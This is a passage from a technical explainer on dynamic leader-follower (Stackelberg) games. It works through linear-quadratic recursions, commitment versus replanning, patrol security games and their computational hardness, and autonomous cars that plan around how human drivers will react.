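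| | Leader's pushes | Follower's pushes | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, kept | −0.167, 0 | −0.500, −0.167 | 0.1667 | 0.4167 |
| Replanning, follower trusts the plan | −0.167, −0.067 | −0.500, −0.133 | 0.1611 | 0.3967 |
| Replanning, follower foresees the change | −0.167, −0.072 | −0.474, −0.144 | 0.1826 | 0.3951 |
| Feedback | −0.182, −0.070 | −0.465, −0.141 | 0.1823 | 0.3804 |

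Against a follower with foresight, the replanning leader's cost is only 0.0003 higher than the feedback leader's, because the replanning leader chose its first push for a plan it was never going to carry out. Being unable to commit has a much larger effect, adding about 0.016 to both leaders' costs.

The follower also gains here when the leader breaks the plan, since the leader had promised to do nothing and then does something. The follower does better still under feedback play, when the leader cannot commit at all. Both results are reversed in the tax example, so neither holds in general. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies LQ games with one leader and a very large number of followers. In its simulations, as in the trolley example, feedback was generally better for the followers and the fixed plan was better for the leader.

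### A plan the leader would keep, and a rule it would not

The weakly time-consistent plan of *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* lies between the fixed plan and feedback. It treats the leader at each stage as a separate player who controls only that stage's action and takes the later actions as given numbers. The follower responds to the whole sequence. In the trolley game, the leader at the second stage chooses $u_1=-x_1/5$. The leader at the first stage chooses −1/6 whatever $u_1$ is, because the two pushes do not interact in its cost. Together these conditions give pushes of −1/6 and −5/72, and the leader's cost is 0.1725.

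This is less than the feedback cost, although both leaders end up covering a fifth of the remaining distance. As in the tax example, the plan works only if the follower takes the later action as fixed. A follower who realises the leader will push harder when the trolley is further out does less at the first stage.

A leader who can commit to a rule does much better. It could announce a target position for the trolley, $\bar x=(1+u_0)/5$, and commit to pushing the trolley *away* from the mark at the second stage by five times any excess over that target. The follower's best response is to bring the trolley exactly to the target, so the leader never has to carry out the threat. The leader's cost is then 0.048 and the follower's 0.635. With a multiplier of 45 and a correspondingly nearer target, the leader's cost falls to about 0.002. The leader can bring its cost as close to zero as it likes,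 so no best rule exists. Lü and colleagues describe the same difficulty in continuous time. To keep the problem finite, the modeller has to cap how steeply the leader's rule can respond to the state. The best rule then generally responds as steeply as the cap allows, so the answer depends on the cap the modeller picked.

### The same calculation with matrices

Real problems have several state variables and several controls. The feedback method carries over almost unchanged, with matrices in place of the fractions above. Let the dynamics be

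$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+B^Lu_t+B^Fv_t,$$

and let each player pay $x^\top Q^ix$ for the state at every stage, including the last, plus $u^\top R^Lu$ or $v^\top R^Fv$ for its own action. The value functions are then also quadratic: player $i$'s cost from state $x$ onward is $x^\top V^i_tx$ for some matrix $V^i_t$. *When the Correct Model Fails* gives the recursion that computes these matrices. It starts from $V^i_T=Q^i$ after the last action.

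At each stage, the follower looks at where the trolley, car or economy would go if it did nothing, which is $Ax+B^Lu$, and corrects a part of it:

$$v=-K^F_t(Ax+B^Lu),\qquad K^F_t=\left(R^F+B^{F\top}V^F_{t+1}B^F\right)^{-1}B^{F\top}V^F_{t+1}.$$

Let $M_t=I-B^FK^F_t$, the part of the movement that survives the follower's correction. The leader sees its own action pass through this matrix before it affects the next state, so its best action is

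$$u=-K^L_tx,\qquad K^L_t=\left(R^L+B^{L\top}M_t^\top V^L_{t+1}M_tB^L\right)^{-1}B^{L\top}M_t^\top V^L_{t+1}M_tA.$$

Engineers call $K^F_t$ and $K^L_t$ gains. With both gains in hand, the next state is $P_tx$, where $P_t=M_t(A-B^LK^L_t)$, and the value matrices one stage earlier are

$$V^L_t=Q^L+P_t^\top V^L_{t+1}P_t+K^{L\top}_tR^LK^L_t,$$

$$V^F_t=Q^F+P_t^\top V^F_{t+1}P_t+U_t^\top R^FU_t,\qquad U_t=K^F_t(A-B^LK^L_t).$$

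The published formula for $V^L_t$ has the follower's gain in its last term, apparently by mistake. With the leader's gain there instead, the recursion reproduces the trolley figures. In the trolley game every matrix is the number 1, so the gains at the last stage are $K^F=1/2$ and $K^L=1/5$, and the values carried back are $6/5$ and $33/25$, as before. The recursion also includes a term for the starting position, which adds 1 to each total.

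Recursions of this form are called Riccati equations. This game has two, rather than the one for a single decision-maker, and they must be solved together because each player's gain changes the other's future costs.

The solution is unique if each $Q^i$ is positive semidefinite, so that no state has a negative cost, and each $R^i$ is positive definite, so that every nonzero action has a positive cost. If the value matrices at one stage are positive semidefinite, the matrices to be inverted are positive definite, so the inverses exist and each player has exactly one best action. The new value matrices are sums of positive semidefinite terms, so the same argument applies at each earlier stage, back to the first. The players' rules are linear as a result of the derivation, not by assumption. This holds for any finite number of stages.

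Each stage requires multiplying and inverting matrices, and with ordinary methods the time this takes grows with the cube of their size. The grid for the two merging cars has a hundred million states, while an LQ recursion with the same number of variables stores two symmetric 8-by-8 matrices per stage, which contain 72 different numbers. Doubling the number of state variables makes each stage roughly eight times slower, but it would square the size of the grid. The reduction comes entirely from the game's special form, in which a quadratic function describes the cost everywhere, so there is no need to compute it state by state. Few realistic games have this form, but solvers for nonlinear games use LQ games as intermediate steps.

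A fixed plan is no easier to compute than a feedback solution. *When the Correct Model Fails* also gives a formula for the open-loop solution, which stacks the actions of all stages into one long vector. Solving the resulting system directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of stages, while the feedback recursion takes time proportional to the number of stages.

### When replanning is a good substitute

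Outside the linear-quadratic (LQ) case, fixed plans are often much easier to compute than feedback policies, because the planner needs only one trajectory rather than a rule for every state. Many engineers therefore solve for a new fixed plan at every step and hope that the result resembles feedback play. Whether it does depends largely on how much the follower's expectations about the leader's later actions affect what the follower does now.

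*A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms* (Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona, 2025) studies an oil market in which it does not depend on this at all. The leader is a cartel that owns a deposit that is cheap to exploit. The followers are a "fringe" of infinitely many tiny firms that pump from a second, more expensive deposit. A renewable substitute caps the oil price. The cartel can flood the market to keep the fringe out, share the market, or wait until the fringe has used up its deposit. With figures from an earlier study of the oil market, sharing earned the cartel about 50% more than flooding, and waiting earned it slightly less than flooding.

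No fringe firm can affect the price or noticeably lower the shared deposit. If a firm left oil in the ground for a better year, the others would pump it. Each firm therefore produces at full capacity whenever the price exceeds its costs and stops when the price falls below them. The cartel's promises about next year don't affect this decision, so the cartel's problem becomes an ordinary optimisation for a single decision-maker. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona prove that the feedback and fixed-plan solutions produce the same extraction from any starting stocks.

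The two solutions coincide here because the fringe firms have nothing to gain by looking ahead. Being small would not be enough, since the many small firms in the tax example could not affect the tax either, but had to guess it before building. If each fringe firm had its own deposit, it would compare today's price with the price it expected later, and the cartel's announcements would matter again. The two solutions also coincide in the shared-effort game of Hernández and colleagues, where the follower has no reason to look ahead.

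The trolley game is close to these cases. Foreseeing the leader's extra help changes the follower's first push only from 0.5 to 0.474, so replanning gives nearly the same result as feedback.

Li and colleagues report a game in which replanning fails badly. Two players move in a plane. The leader wants the follower to reach the origin, and the follower wants to catch the leader. Each player's objective also penalizes its own movement. In their plots, the feedback leader moves towards the origin and draws the follower after it, while the leader that replans an open-loop solution waits where it is. They conclude that engineers need methods designed for feedback equilibria.

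The game comes from Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*. With the costs printed there, a hand calculation does not reproduce the waiting. The two coordinates are independent, so take one of them, with two stages and costs on the next two positions. Let the leader start at $a$ and the follower at $b$. The leader's first move is

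$$-0.436a-0.177b\ \text{ under feedback,}\qquad -0.426a-0.180b\ \text{ under a fixed plan.}$$

If both start at 1, these are −0.613 and −0.607. The second move in the fixed plan is then −0.311, but a leader that replans chooses −0.193, which matches the feedback move to three decimals.

The leader would not wait in a longer game either. Suppose both players start on the same side of the origin and the leader plans to stay put. If it instead moved a small distance $\varepsilon$ towards the origin and stayed there, the move would cost $\varepsilon^2$. The follower's whole path would shift towards the origin by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and for small $\varepsilon$ the leader's gain from this shift outweighs the cost of the move.

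The leader does wait if the two players choose fixed plans *simultaneously*. It then takes the follower's path as given, and it has no reason to move because its cost depends only on the follower's position and its own effort. The 2023 paper is about simultaneous play, where the first player's opening move from the same starting point does differ, at 0 with fixed plans and −0.357 with feedback. The plotted comparison may therefore have used the simultaneous solution for the open-loop leader. The example is weak evidence against replanning in leader-follower games, though the case for feedback methods does not rest on it alone.

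Fixed plans and feedback differ more when unexpected events occur. Suppose a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the trolley between the two stages. The shock adds $1.2\sigma^2$ to the feedback leader's expected cost, but it adds $2\sigma^2$ to the leader's expected cost if both players have to carry out the pushes they chose at the start. Once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.14, the feedback leader has a lower expected cost than a leader whose promise is perfectly reliable. If only the leader is bound and the follower can adjust, this threshold rises to about 0.56. A leader that replans responds to the shock just as the feedback leader does, so it has the flexibility that a fixed plan lacks. However, it still forecasts the follower's behavior incorrectly, because at each step it assumes that the follower believes a plan that the leader is about to replace.

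### When the leader revises its view of the follower

So far the leader has known the follower's costs. But a delivery robot moving among pedestrians has to estimate what they want, and may change its estimate partway. *When the Correct Model Fails* shows that a leader that knows the follower's true costs from the start does not always have a lower cost than one that is mistaken about them. This holds for both fixed plans and feedback.

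In the fixed-plan example, the state is a single number that starts at 7.6 and grows by 70% per stage if neither player acts. The game has five stages, and after the third the leader computes a new plan for the last two. The example is solved for two leaders, one who knows the follower's true costs and one who believes throughout that effort costs the follower less than half as much as it does. The follower always responds optimally to the leader's announced plan.

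The correct leader's total cost is 1,493.9, and the mistaken leader's is 1,390.6. The mistaken leader has a higher cost after the third stage (162.9 against 50.7), but its lower cost earlier on more than makes up for this. It expects an eager follower, so it announces a plan in which it does little at first and later pushes the state *away* from zero. The follower believes the announcement and works much harder, with a first action of −13.4 instead of −7.5. When the leader replans, it drops those later actions and pushes the state towards zero.

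The advantage comes from abandoning the plan, as it did with the trolley. Based on the published actions, if both leaders had kept their original plans to the end, the total cost would have been about 1,650 for the leader with the correct belief and about 1,920 for the mistaken one. A correct belief gives the best plan for a leader that will carry it out, but this leader stops after three stages. A follower who expected the leader to stop would have less reason to work so hard at the start.

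Feedback play does not remove the problem, even though a feedback leader has no reason to revise its policy while its beliefs stay the same. In the second example, the true follower cares little about the state and strongly dislikes effort, but the mistaken leader believes the opposite and never learns otherwise. Over eight stages, the mistaken leader's total loss is 299.4, lower than the correct leader's 347.2. The mistaken leader does almost nothing, with a feedback gain of about 0.01 in most stages, compared with about 0.31 for the correct leader. The follower expects no help, so it raises its own gain from about 0.27 to 0.37.

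Here the leader's false belief has the same effect as a commitment. A leader that knows the truth would like to promise to stay idle, but the follower knows that at every stage the leader would find it worthwhile to step in. The mistaken leader does stay idle, because it thinks the follower will handle everything. The general result in *When the Correct Model Fails* relies on the same effect. If announcing some other sequence of gains in advance would leave the leader better off than the feedback solution, then some false belief would lead it to play that sequence.

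That result guarantees only that a helpful mistake exists. To see how often mistakes help, the same paper simulates a leader that has to follow a path while avoiding a follower, using 1,000 random starts for each comparison. The follower may be trying to track the leader, trying to avoid it, or indifferent to it. A wrong belief sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader, but the correct belief always did when the follower was indifferent. With fixed plans, wrong beliefs gave the lowest cost more often when the leader replanned more often, while with feedback the timing of the update made no difference.

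On average, the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost in every setting, and the wrong beliefs usually led to much higher costs. A leader that started with equal odds on the three intentions and updated them from the follower's movements also did nearly as well as possible on average. A leader cannot tell in advance which wrong beliefs will happen to help, so it is still sensible to estimate the follower's intentions as accurately as possible.

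## Patrol games: why exact solutions become too costly to compute

The trolley game's state was a single number, and because its costs were quadratic, one formula gave the solution for every position. In a patrol game, the leader is a patroller guarding several places and the follower is an intruder looking for an unguarded one. This game has no such formula, so a planner has to compute the value of each position separately.

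Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, describe a small example in which one boat patrols five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor, moving only between neighbouring targets. At each step the intruder sees where the boat is and knows the probabilities of its next move. The intruder may wait or attack any target, and an attack ends the game. If the boat moves to the attacked target, neither side gains anything. Otherwise the intruder gains the target's value and the patroller loses it. The intruder reasons perfectly, though human attackers may not.

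The patroller leads by setting the probabilities of its moves. The intruder responds to these probabilities without seeing the chosen move, because it could easily avoid the boat if it knew where the boat would go next. Once the future values are known, the planner can find the best probabilities at any state by solving one linear program for each intruder action. Each program finds the probabilities that are best for the patroller among those that make that action a best response, and the planner keeps the best of these solutions. The harbour game has only six states (five boat positions, plus one for after an attack), so the feedback recursion is quick.

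Larger patrol games become harder to solve exactly for two unrelated reasons. The number of states can become too large to compute with, and a patroller that commits in advance may need a plan that depends on the entire history of play.

### Too many states

In its simplest form, the feedback recursion tries every pair of actions at every state and step, so its work is

$$\text{states}\times\text{leader actions}\times\text{follower actions}\times\text{steps}.$$

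A game with one patroller and one intruder on a map of 100 squares, with five moves each, has 10,000 states and 25 pairs of moves per state. Computing 100 steps takes 25 million evaluations, which a laptop can do in seconds. A second patroller multiplies the states by 100 and the leader's actions by five, so the same calculation takes 500 times as long.

Boats on open water require much more computation. Each has a position and a speed in two directions, so two boats need eight numbers. With 20 grid points for each number, there are $20^8$, or $2.56\times10^{10}$, states. If each player has ten actions, each state needs only 100 evaluations per step, but over 100 steps the total is $2.56\times10^{14}$, which takes about three days at a billion per second. Storing both players' values for a single step takes about 410 gigabytes. The actual computation takes longer because boats rarely land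 exactly on a grid point, and ordinary linear interpolation between grid points in eight dimensions reads 256 stored values each time.

Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The same problem arises when the grid is made finer. With 20 points across a bay two kilometres wide, the points are about 100 metres apart, and halving that distance multiplies the number of states by 256.

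Parallel hardware greatly speeds up solving a game of fixed size. Within one step, the calculation at each state depends only on values from the following step, so thousands of processors can work on different states at once. A thousand processors would cut three days to about four minutes, if they could share the stored values fast enough. The steps still have to run in order, from last to first.

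Each additional number in the state still multiplies the work by 20, so a thousandfold increase in computing power allows only two more numbers. A third boat adds four numbers, so finishing in the same time would require 160,000 times as many processors.

### When the patroller needs a memory

A plan that depends on the past can be enormous even when the game has few states. If each round has four possible outcomes, there are $4^{20}$ histories after 20 rounds, or about $10^{12}$. A patroller committing to a fully history-dependent plan would have to specify an action for each of them. The feedback recursion depends on the history only through the current state.

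Histories matter because the leader can use them to reward and punish. Vorobeychik and Singh give an example, suggested by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, that can be adapted to a patrol. In the first round the intruder can cut a fence, in which case it gains a tiny amount and the patroller loses a large amount $M$. In the second round the patroller can fine the intruder $M$ without changing its own payoff. The state in the second round is the same whether or not the intruder cut the fence.

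A patroller whose rule depends only on the state fines intruders equally often whether or not they cut the fence, so the intruder cuts it and the patroller loses $M$. A patroller that remembers what the intruder did can commit to fining only those who cut the fence, and lose nothing. Since $M$ can be any size, the best rule without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule with memory.

Adding "fence cut" to the state would solve the problem here, even for a feedback patroller, because imposing the fine costs nothing. If it cost a cent, only a patroller bound by an earlier commitment would impose the fine.

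The example disproved a published theorem that stationary policies (the same rule at every date) are always good enough for a leader that commits. Vorobeychik and Singh, who included the theorem in the original version of their paper, now mark it as false. Their proof assumed that some policy is best for the leader from every state, and it relied on backward induction. As the tax example showed, a committed leader's plan is not best from every state and cannot be found by backward induction.

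Stationary policies suffice in two special cases. One is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in the harbour patrol. The other is a team game, where both players have the same payoffs and discount the future equally. A team can solve its problem as a single decision-maker would and then give each player its part of the solution, and neither player could do better with any other plan.

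### How hard is the best commitment?

*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) examines how hard it is to compute the leader's best commitment for the whole game. In a stochastic game, the current state and actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The paper compares cases that differ in how much the leader can remember and whether the leader can send the follower signals about its future actions.

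| Leader's memory | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of rounds | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The whole history | NP-hard | Can be approximated in polynomial time |

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof for a leader with full memory and no signals also works as a patrol story. (This version leaves out discounting.)

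An intruder can turn back and lose $W$, or go on and arrive at one of $N$ checkpoints at random. At checkpoint $i$ it can surrender its cargo, in which case it loses $Nw_i$ and the patroller gains $Np_i$, or it can refuse. If it refuses, the patroller may fine it $Nw_i$ but gains nothing by doing so.

At a checkpoint where the patroller has committed to a fine, the intruder loses as much by refusing as by surrendering, so it breaks the tie in the patroller's favour and surrenders. Where there is no fine, the intruder refuses and loses nothing. Its expected loss from going on is therefore the sum of $w_i$ over the checkpoints with fines, and it goes on only if that sum is at most $W$. The patroller wants the set of checkpoints with the largest total $p_i$ whose total $w_i$ is at most $W$. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and it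 is NP-hard.

None of this makes the feedback equilibrium hard to compute. Suppose imposing a fine costs the patroller a cent. The committed patroller's problem doesn't change, because the intruder always surrenders wherever a fine is threatened, so the patroller never has to impose one. A feedback patroller would never pay the cent, so the intruder never surrenders, and the recursion finds this equilibrium in a few steps. If fines are free, the feedback patroller is indifferent about imposing them, and there are many feedback equilibria. Finding one is still easy, but finding the best one for the patroller is the knapsack problem again.

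Letchford and colleagues use a different proof for leaders with little or no memory. The leader has to set a series of switches so that every condition on a list holds. If it cannot remember which condition it is dealing with, it has to find one combination of settings that satisfies them all, which is a standard hard problem in logic. A leader with full memory could change the settings for each condition, so this proof does not apply to it.

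Signals can be valuable, and their timing matters. Suppose the follower can stop immediately and get 2, or go on to a second choice. There it can stop, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, or continue. If it continues, the leader gets 0 and decides whether the follower gets 3 or 0. The leader commits to making this decision by a coin toss, and tells the follower the result just before the follower's second choice. The follower then continues if the result is 3 and otherwise stops for 1. Going on therefore gives the follower 2 on average, the same as stopping immediately, so it is willing to go on (a slightly biased coin removes the tie). The leader gets 1 on average.

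If the leader announced the result before the first choice, the follower would stop immediately whenever the news was bad. If the leader announced it too late, the follower would expect only 1.5 from continuing, so it would take the 2 at the start. The leader would get nothing in either case.

Signals also make the problem easier to solve. For each state, the method of Letchford and colleagues approximates the set of payoff pairs that the leader could promise from there onward. A promised pair replaces all the histories that might have led to it, so the method never has to list them. In their experiments on random games, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states and the number of action pairs. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer later developed efficient methods with signals for turn-taking games (*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*,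 2023).

### A state that includes every possible follower

In December 2025, Dibangoye and colleagues published a dynamic-programming theory for the harder case of full memory and no signals, with a leader that commits for the whole game. Backward induction on ordinary states fails for such a leader, so they look for a larger kind of state on which it works.

Suppose the leader has fixed its rules for the first three stages. Each plan the follower could have used during those stages gives a different probability distribution over the current state and over what each player has seen and done. Together, these distributions form a credible set, which serves as the new state for planning. The current credible set and the leader's rule for the fourth stage exactly determine the next credible set. After the last stage, the planner looks for the distribution with the highest total payoff for the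 follower, because a rational follower would have chosen the plan that produces it. The leader's payoff under that distribution is the value of the leader's policy.

This turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker, to which the principle of optimality applies again. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the best policy in the new problem is also the best commitment in the original game.

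The new state is very large. In their patrolling game, with five moves and six states, a player has $5^{31}$ possible deterministic plans for two stages and $5^{931}$ for three. The algorithm therefore works with a sample of credible sets. At each one it solves an optimisation problem that mixes continuous variables with yes-or-no choices, and it treats any other credible set like the nearest one in the sample. If $m$ is the largest payoff in one stage, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $\ell$ the number of stages and $\sigma$ the largest distance from any credible set to the nearest sampled one, the published bound on the leader's loss simplifies to

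$$2m\sigma\left(1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+\dots+\ell\gamma^{\ell-1}\right).$$

With almost no discounting, the bound is close to $m\sigma\ell(\ell+1)$, or $42m\sigma$ for six stages. The loss over six stages cannot exceed $12m$, so the bound is informative only if $\sigma$, which can be as large as 2, is below about 0.29.

The argument for the error bound also has a gap. It relies on a theorem that similar credible sets always have similar values for the leader, but this is false for a patroller with two gates. The patroller guards one gate at a time and gets 1 if the intruder stays at home and 0 if it attacks. The intruder gets 1 for attacking the unguarded gate, 0 for attacking the guarded one and 0.55 for staying at home. If the patroller guards gate A with probability 0.55, an attack on gate B succeeds with probability 0.55, and the intruder stays at home because ties are broken in the patroller's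 favour. If the patroller guards gate A with probability 0.551, the intruder attacks gate B. The patroller's payoff drops from 1 to 0, although the two credible sets are almost identical. The exact reduction does not depend on this theorem, but the error bound is in doubt for games with such jumps.

The experiments compare six planners. One uses the whole history, another uses only the current state, and a third uses backward induction. These are the leader's payoffs for those three over six stages in four of the five test games, with computing times in seconds:

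| Game | Whole history | Current state | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 (3.68) | 4.67 (0.11) | 1 (0.17) |
| Match | 0 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) |
| Patrolling | 0 (66.23) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (0.14) |
| Broadcast channel | 5.93 (208.6) | 5.93 (0.59) | 5.93 (0.09) |

In the centipede game, players take turns to either end the game by taking the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Match is based on the same counterexample as the fence story, and only the planner with a memory avoids the loss. Patrolling is zero-sum and the broadcast channel is a team game, so memory doesn't help in either, as Vorobeychik and Singh's analysis implies. It only makes the calculation hundreds or thousands of times slower than backward induction. A fourth planner, which assumes that the follower cares only about its immediate reward, earned the same as backward induction. The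 other two planners, older methods that list complete plans, exceeded the ten-minute limit in every game with three or more stages.

Backward induction's low scores, which Dibangoye and colleagues describe as failures, are failures only if the leader can commit. In the paper's example, a four-move centipede game, a leader that cannot commit takes the pot at once and gets 1, which is the correct feedback solution. A leader that can commit promises to let the pot grow and gets 2.

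### An intruder with unknown aims

Histories also matter when the patroller does not know what the intruder wants. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, April 2025) studies a leader that plays the same game for several rounds against one follower. The follower belongs to one of several types, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. At the start, the leader commits to a policy that sets the probabilities of its actions in each round based on the follower's past actions. The follower knows this policy and cares about its total payoff, so it may act against its immediate interest to hide its type.

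In one example, a single patroller protects two targets. Half of all intruders value the first target twice as much as the second, and the other half have the opposite preference. The patroller gets 1 in each round it guards the target under attack. It earns 0.5 per round if it guards the targets with the best fixed probabilities. If its policy responds to earlier attacks, it earns 0.562 per round over two rounds and 0.588 over five, even though the intruder knows how the patroller will use what it learns.

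This is again a commitment for the whole game. Albert and colleagues point out that learning is harder for a leader that cannot commit, because the follower expects the leader to exploit whatever it learns. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after firms that produce less than they could to avoid a higher target next year.

The exact policy has separate probabilities for every sequence of follower actions. Albert and colleagues therefore propose two shorter policies. The Markovian policy depends only on the round and the follower's latest action. The First-$k$ policy responds to what happens in the first $k$ rounds and then keeps its probabilities fixed. The table below gives the number of continuous variables in each optimisation problem with $m$ leader actions, $n$ follower actions, $K$ types and $T$ rounds. The last column applies the formulas to seven rounds with ten leader actions,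 five follower actions and two types.

| Policy | Continuous variables, up to a constant | Seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $TKmn^T$ | 10.9 million |
| First-3 | $4Kmn^4$ | 50,000 |
| Markovian | $TKmn^2$ | 3,500 |

The smallest problem was sometimes slower to solve than a larger one. In random games of this size, the Markovian policy took about 73 seconds for four rounds but more than three hours for six. First-3 took about 75 minutes whether there were five, six or seven rounds. The likely reason is that the number of yes-or-no variables encoding the follower's choices keeps growing with the number of rounds under the Markovian policy, but stops growing under First-3. The exact policy took about an hour for four rounds and did not finish within three hours for five.

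Over four rounds, the Markovian policy earned almost as much as the exact one, averaging 0.95 per round against 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Albert and colleagues also call First-$k$ near-optimal, but their results do not really test this. With four rounds or fewer, First-3 is the exact policy, because the last round can already depend on all the earlier ones. For longer games they had no exact result to compare it with, and could show only that First-3 did slightly better than the best single-round strategy in which the follower reports its type (0.96 against 0.94).

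### What each shortcut gives up

A planner can reduce the number of grid points by simplifying the model. If boats can change speed instantly, the state no longer needs to include their speeds, and the $2.56\times10^{10}$ grid points become 160,000. Planners for automated cars simplify the dynamics for the same reason. The solution is exact for the simplified boats, but it may require turns that a real boat cannot make, or depend on catching an intruder who would actually escape.

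Restricting the leader's memory prevents it from using threats and rewards that depend on the follower's earlier actions. The leader loses nothing from this in zero-sum and team games, but it loses $M$ in the fence example. The restricted problem may also still be hard to solve. With only two actions per player, Vorobeychik and Singh's exact program for the best stationary commitment took over six minutes on average with five states and over half an hour with six, and it found a usable solution in only 80% of cases.

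They got better solutions about 75 times faster by allowing the leader only five different probability values. They also give a bound on the loss from this rounding, but the two-gate patrol is a counterexample. Guarding each gate half the time deters the intruder. If the patroller can use only multiples of 0.2, one gate is unguarded at least 60% of the time, so the intruder attacks. The patroller then loses its whole payoff of 1, although the bound is 0.2.

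Approximate dynamic programming keeps the full state but computes values only at a sample of states. The planner fits a formula or a neural network to these values and uses the fitted function to compute values for the previous step. A quadratic function of eight variables has only 45 coefficients. For a single decision-maker, an error of at most $\delta$ in the future values reduces the value achieved by at most $2\delta$ per step. This bound does not hold for a leader, because a small error in the follower's values can change the predicted response. For example, suppose a patroller wants to guard gate A as often as possible without causing the intruder to attack, and the highest probability that achieves this is 0.55. If the patroller overestimates the intruder's value of staying at home by 0.001, it will choose 0.551, and the intruder will attack.

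Solving the game only near one trajectory saves the most computation. The planner starts with a guess at how both boats will move, approximates the dynamics and cost functions around that path, solves the simpler game, and repeats the process from the improved path. The computation then grows polynomially with the number of state variables, as it did for linear-quadratic games, so adding a third boat is feasible. But the solution only applies near the chosen path, and becomes useless if something unexpected moves the boats too far from it. If the first guess takes the boat north of an island, small improvements may never lead to the southern route, even if it is better. The calculation also has to track how the follower's response changes along the path, including higher derivatives of its policy that take a lot of computation.

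## An autonomous car overtaking a human driver

An autonomous car in heavy traffic often needs a gap that does not exist yet. A human driver would edge towards the next lane and see whether someone makes room. Many planners cannot do this, because they predict where the other cars will go and then treat those predictions as moving obstacles. A car that plans this way may wait a long time, because its predictions do not account for how its own movement could open a gap.

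If the car is the leader and the human driver is the follower, the planner can account for the driver's reaction. Researchers at Berkeley built two planners on this idea, in 2016 and 2018. The planners differ in how much of the car's plan the driver is assumed to foresee. Three people worked on both, so the main objection to the first planner comes partly from people who designed it.

### A driver who responds to the whole plan

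*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models a car that chooses a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and a driver who makes the best response to the whole sequence. The sequence is an open-loop Stackelberg plan, and the car replans after every step.

In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the thesis that includes this work, Sadigh (2017) gives two reasons for simplifying the game so much. The full game, in which neither side knows the other's reward, takes too much computation to solve even when states and actions are finite, and no known method could handle continuous ones. Sadigh also considers it a poor model of drivers, because people "do not solve games in everyday tasks".

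In the simplified model, the driver extrapolates the car's plan from its movements so far and does whatever is best given that plan. Sadigh assumes the driver guesses the plan exactly, on the grounds that it is short enough to extrapolate.

The planner also needs a reward function that represents what the driver wants. To find one, the researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator and looked for a function that made the recorded driving likely, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The function is a weighted sum of features such as speed, heading, distance from the middle of the lane and distance from other cars.

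### The influence term

Let $u$ be the car's planned sequence, $v$ the driver's, and $R^L$ and $R^F$ their total rewards. The driver's best response is $v^*(u)$. To improve its plan, the planner needs to know how the car's reward changes when $u$ changes slightly:

$$\frac{dR^L}{du}=\frac{\partial R^L}{\partial u}+\frac{\partial R^L}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial u}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the change, with the driver's actions held fixed. The second is the influence term, which measures how the driver's reaction affects the car.

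The planner has no formula for $v^*$, but it can still find the derivative. At a best response, no small change in $v$ improves the driver's reward, so $\partial R^F/\partial v=0$. This must remain true as $u$ changes. Differentiating the condition with respect to $u$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial u}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R^F}{\partial v^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R^F}{\partial v\,\partial u}.$$

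In the last stage of the trolley game, the two second derivatives of the follower's cost are 4 and 2, so the formula gives $-1/2$. The follower pushes half a unit less for each extra unit the leader pushes, which matches the direct solution.

The duopoly shows how much the influence term matters. If the leader produces $x$ and the follower produces $q$, the direct effect on the leader's profit of producing more is $12-2x-q$. Setting this to zero, with the follower at its best response, gives a leader output of 4, the same as in simultaneous play. The influence term adds $x/2$, because the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces, and this raises the leader's output to 6. A planner that leaves out the influence term therefore does not act as a leader, even if it predicts the follower's response correctly.

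The formula describes only small changes. Suppose a driver would let the car in if it moved early but close the gap if it moved late. The derivative at one plan does not capture this switch, so the planner may miss a better plan on the other side of it.

### Ten people in a driving simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner in three situations. In each, they compared a car rewarded only for safe, fast driving with one also rewarded for making the human driver do something specific.

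The car pulled in front of the driver when it was given an extra reward for slowing the driver down. When it was rewarded for moving the driver to one side, it blocked two lanes so that the driver would use the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to encourage the driver to go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed as signals.

Ten people then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive against the car. In all three situations they changed their behaviour in the intended direction, and each effect was statistically significant ($p<0.0001$). They did not behave exactly like the simulated driver in the planner's model.

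The results show that the car can influence people, but they are weaker evidence that people respond to its whole plan, because a driver who notices the car only once it is in front will also brake. Separating the two explanations would require measuring whether drivers react before the manoeuvre begins. Sadigh also notes that the work used a simple simulator with a single human driver, and that the model of the driver would not work well in adversarial situations.

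### The objection: nobody can see seconds ahead

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that this model makes the human driver a pure follower, who accepts the car's future path as fixed and adapts to it without trying to influence it. In the model, the driver must also see that path or predict it exactly, which is realistic only over very short periods.

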